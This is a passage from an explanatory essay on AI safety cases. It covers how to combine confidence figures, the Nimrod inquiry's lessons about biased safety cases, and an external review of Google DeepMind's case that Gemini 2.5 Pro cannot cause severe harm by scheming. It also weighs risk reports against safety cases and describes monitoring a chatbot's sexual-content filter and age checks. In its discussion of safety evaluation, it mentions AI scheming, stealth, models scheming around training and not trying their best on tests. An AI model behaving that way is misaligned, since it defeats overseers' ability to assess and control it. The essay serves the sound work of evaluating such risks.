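Adding a second filter may help less than the company expects. If the second filter catches 99% of sexual answers in its own tests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, the two together would let through about ten answers a month instead of 999. But if the company trained both on the same labelled examples, both may miss the same slang. If the second filter catches only half of what the first misses, about 500 answers a month still get through. The company should therefore test the second filter on answers that the first has actually missed. Since the first missed none of the 3,000, testers would have to search for its failures.

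### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a decision-maker should have in part of a case about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which has three stages. The developer first builds the positive case, in which sound steps lead from the evidence to the top claim. It then looks for doubts and tries to resolve them. Finally, it lists the doubts that remain, and somebody decides whether they are small enough to accept. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

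The method puts probabilities on the parts only after the argument has passed these checks. The seven-day claim about taking a model offline has seven parts once the assumptions are counted, and all seven must hold. There are two ways to combine them:

product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

Here p is the confidence in each part and d is the doubt about it, or 1 − p. By either formula, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues also tried less favourable figures, including 60% for one part. Multiplying the confidences gave 20%, and subtracting the total doubt from 1 gave a result below zero, which they treated as zero.

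They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions about future behaviour, and a complete case has many more than seven parts. If a case needed ten independent parts like this one, each with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole case would be about 60%.

Only the product formula assumes that the parts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both formulas do. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit on confidence in the whole case, however the parts are related. If all seven parts would be right or wrong together, confidence in the whole is 99.3% rather than 95%. Shared causes therefore make a case stronger than the product suggests when every part has to hold, but weaker when one part is a backup for another, as with the two filters.

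Adding the doubts gives a useful result for the chatbot. The company is 95% confident in the upper limit for its filter. If it is also 95% confident in an upper limit for age prediction, it can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, it needs 97.5% confidence in each. That raises the filter's limit only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.12%, or from 920 failures a month to about 1,130.

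This works because somebody counted the failures, but most parts of a frontier safety case depend on judgement, and a number can make a judgement look more exact than it is. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various doubts were to prove justified. One doubt was that a model might scheme its way around further training, and the average estimate for it was 19%, give or take five points. The answers varied little over ten runs, which shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the models could all be wrong in the same way.

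Many practitioners are also sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the overall figure means little in absolute terms and is best used to compare versions of an argument. More thorough work can also receive a lower figure, because every extra step that carries any doubt reduces it. The sensible course is to give numbers for what the company has measured, describe the rest in words, and use the arithmetic to find the weakest part of the argument.

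### Arguing for the answer one wants

The people who write a safety case usually want the product to go ahead. That gives them a reason to choose tests that the system will pass, and they may do so without noticing. At the chatbot company, the engineers who built the filter might test it with the same kinds of prompt they had in mind when they built it.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had recently written the Nimrod's safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the document called the aircraft safe but left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one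 that killed the crew. The inquiry also found that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". He wanted the military to rename the documents "risk cases", keep them short and write them in-house with the help of front-line staff. He also endorsed advice from engineers at the University of York that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. To make that argument, the author has to list the risks. But he called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

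The length of safety cases remains a problem. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages and that few of the workers they protect are likely to read one. The name "risk case" did not catch on. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

Barrett and colleagues propose dealing with bias by assigning someone to attack the case. The people who write the case argue for safety as a defence lawyer would, and challengers inside and outside the company try to prove them wrong. In one example the paper cites, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. The process differs from a trial because the executive who judges the case also employs both sides. Outside challengers are therefore more useful than internal ones, provided they can see the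 evidence.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

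Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They read the case separately before comparing notes, checked each step of the argument, worked out for themselves how harm might occur, and wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

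Some of the reviewers' doubts concerned scope. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it purely as research.

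The reviewers' most interesting objection was to the first step, where DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. They cited two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. CrowdStrike is a good one, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. It shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, which the first step had largely ruled out, but it doesn't show that a scheming model could do the same.

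The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model had not shown stealth at the level of top humans on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best, and the tests covered few situations. The reviewers also objected that the case relied on testing the model and did not cover how DeepMind had developed it or would supervise its use.

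The reviewers described these judgements in words. Two of them had tried to weigh the evidence numerically and found that the exercise helped them think, but that the results were not directly useful. This supports using numbers sparingly, especially since Bloomfield was one of the reviewers.

His involvement is also a reason to discount some of the findings. The review criticises DeepMind for departing from a notation that Assurance 2.0 uses, which matters much less than the undefined harm. The reviewers also judged the case as if a release depended on it, although it may have been only research. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

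Several of their recommendations would suit any assurance case. A developer should state which decision the case supports, define the harm, describe the system and its surroundings, and say how long the case remains valid. The time limit is especially important for an argument that a model lacks some ability, such as awareness of its situation, because that awareness can make a model more useful and developers are trying to improve it. Reviewers should write down their own view of the risks before they read the developer's. When a developer has to keep evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the case, and show it to trusted reviewers where it can.

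The review took about four months of one person's working time, with no second round to discuss DeepMind's answers. A company that releases a new model every few months would have to involve reviewers well before each launch.

### A safety case or a risk report?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to making safety cases the main way AI companies inform the public about risk. Greenblatt expects that asking researchers to argue for safety will make them worse at noticing danger. If they could not make a good case, they would be under pressure to produce a bad one, because the company would probably carry on anyway. Greenblatt would instead have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, staff views and risks that nobody could rule out. Independent reviewers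 would comment on the report and on anything the company removed from it.

Greenblatt also gives the main objection to this, which is that the choice of document can decide the outcome when evidence is scarce. A failed safety case means the company cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a risk report with little in it means nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like a reason to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that pointing out a poor safety case would make anyone act. As a compromise, Greenblatt suggests that a company might write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

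Feakins and colleagues reply that the criticism applies to the way AI developers have used safety cases, not to safety cases as such. In their view, developers tend to build a model, test it and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it. A proper case would therefore start with development and continue until the system is retired. It would include a log of hazards and what the company did about each, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. Much of what Greenblatt wants in a risk report would already be in that log.

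They are less convincing on how the named person should decide. They recognise that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the harm would seem to count as infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP test resolves this. The test doesn't, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Somebody would still have to value the loss at a finite amount or set a limit on its probability.

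The two documents serve different legal purposes. Greenblatt would accept a report that makes no specific claim about the level of risk. Such a report could inform the public very well, but it would not be enough for a company that has to prove something to a regulator. The chatbot company has to say whether it meets the test and why. It could still write the hazard log first, then have someone who did not write it base the argument on it.

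Experience so far suggests that risk reports have familiar weaknesses. Anthropic's first one ran to 104 pages. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the report, notes that it informs release decisions but doesn't automatically force one, and suggests a section on "Risks Not Considered". An author can leave an awkward risk out of a risk report or an assurance case.

### Keeping the case true after launch

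The company's evidence describes its chatbot as it was on the day of the test. Lee and colleagues propose linking each claim to live measurements, so that the assurance case changes with the system. Whenever the chatbot's underlying model changes, the company should suspend the 0.1% claim until it has rerun its tests, which it can automate.

The company can also check the filter while it is in use. Each month, reviewers could examine a random sample of 3,000 risky prompts from accounts without proof of age. If the failure rate were exactly 0.1%, they would find three failures on average, and eight or more in only about 1% of months. The company could therefore promise to withdraw the claim if reviewers find eight or more in a month. If the rate rose to 0.5%, they would find at least eight in 98% of months. Reviewers should draw the sample from all conversations, not only those the filter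 flagged, because the filter won't flag a prompt it doesn't recognise as sexual. The samples would include intimate messages from children, so few people should see them.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often minors get sexual content, because a teenager who wanted it and got it is unlikely to report the company. Minors who get past the age check also appear as adults in the company's ordinary data. To estimate their number, the company would have to recruit teenagers, with their parents' consent, and see how many can get through. It should also find out how many risky prompts minors send, since the whole calculation depends on that figure.

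Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but may no longer be, because of AI-generated text and hurried releases. They want the person who makes the decision to sign a separate statement of what they do and don't understand, and to show that they can explain the case, challenge it and predict what would happen if something changed. The head of the chatbot company, for instance, should be able to work out that if age prediction missed 16% of minors instead of 8%, another 16,000 would have the adult version. The proposal is at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues tried it on two scenarios, one about a fictional robot maker, and devised tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone.

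### Answering yes or no

Suppose a regulator asks the company whether its chatbot keeps sexual content from under-18s. Under the original design, the truthful answer is no. The company can add that it estimates 16,000 minors have the adult version and that the rest have a filter. It should not answer "yes, with 99.9% effectiveness", because the 99.9% applies only to users who have the filter.

Even if the company starts requiring proof of age, the answer to that question is still no, because some minors will get past the check and the filter may sometimes fail. But if the law asks whether users must prove they are over 18 before they can use sexually explicit features, the company can answer yes, provided it has checked every account. It should then say how strong the proof is, how many minors it thinks get past the check, and when it last measured this.

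If a form has room only for a tick, the company should decide whether it meets the legal test, tick accordingly, and keep its reasons and figures in a dated file. If the law requires reasonable steps, the company can tick "yes" even if it expects some failures. If the law sets a maximum failure rate and the company has too little evidence to show that its product stays below it, the company has to say that it has not shown compliance, even if its engineers believe the product is good enough.
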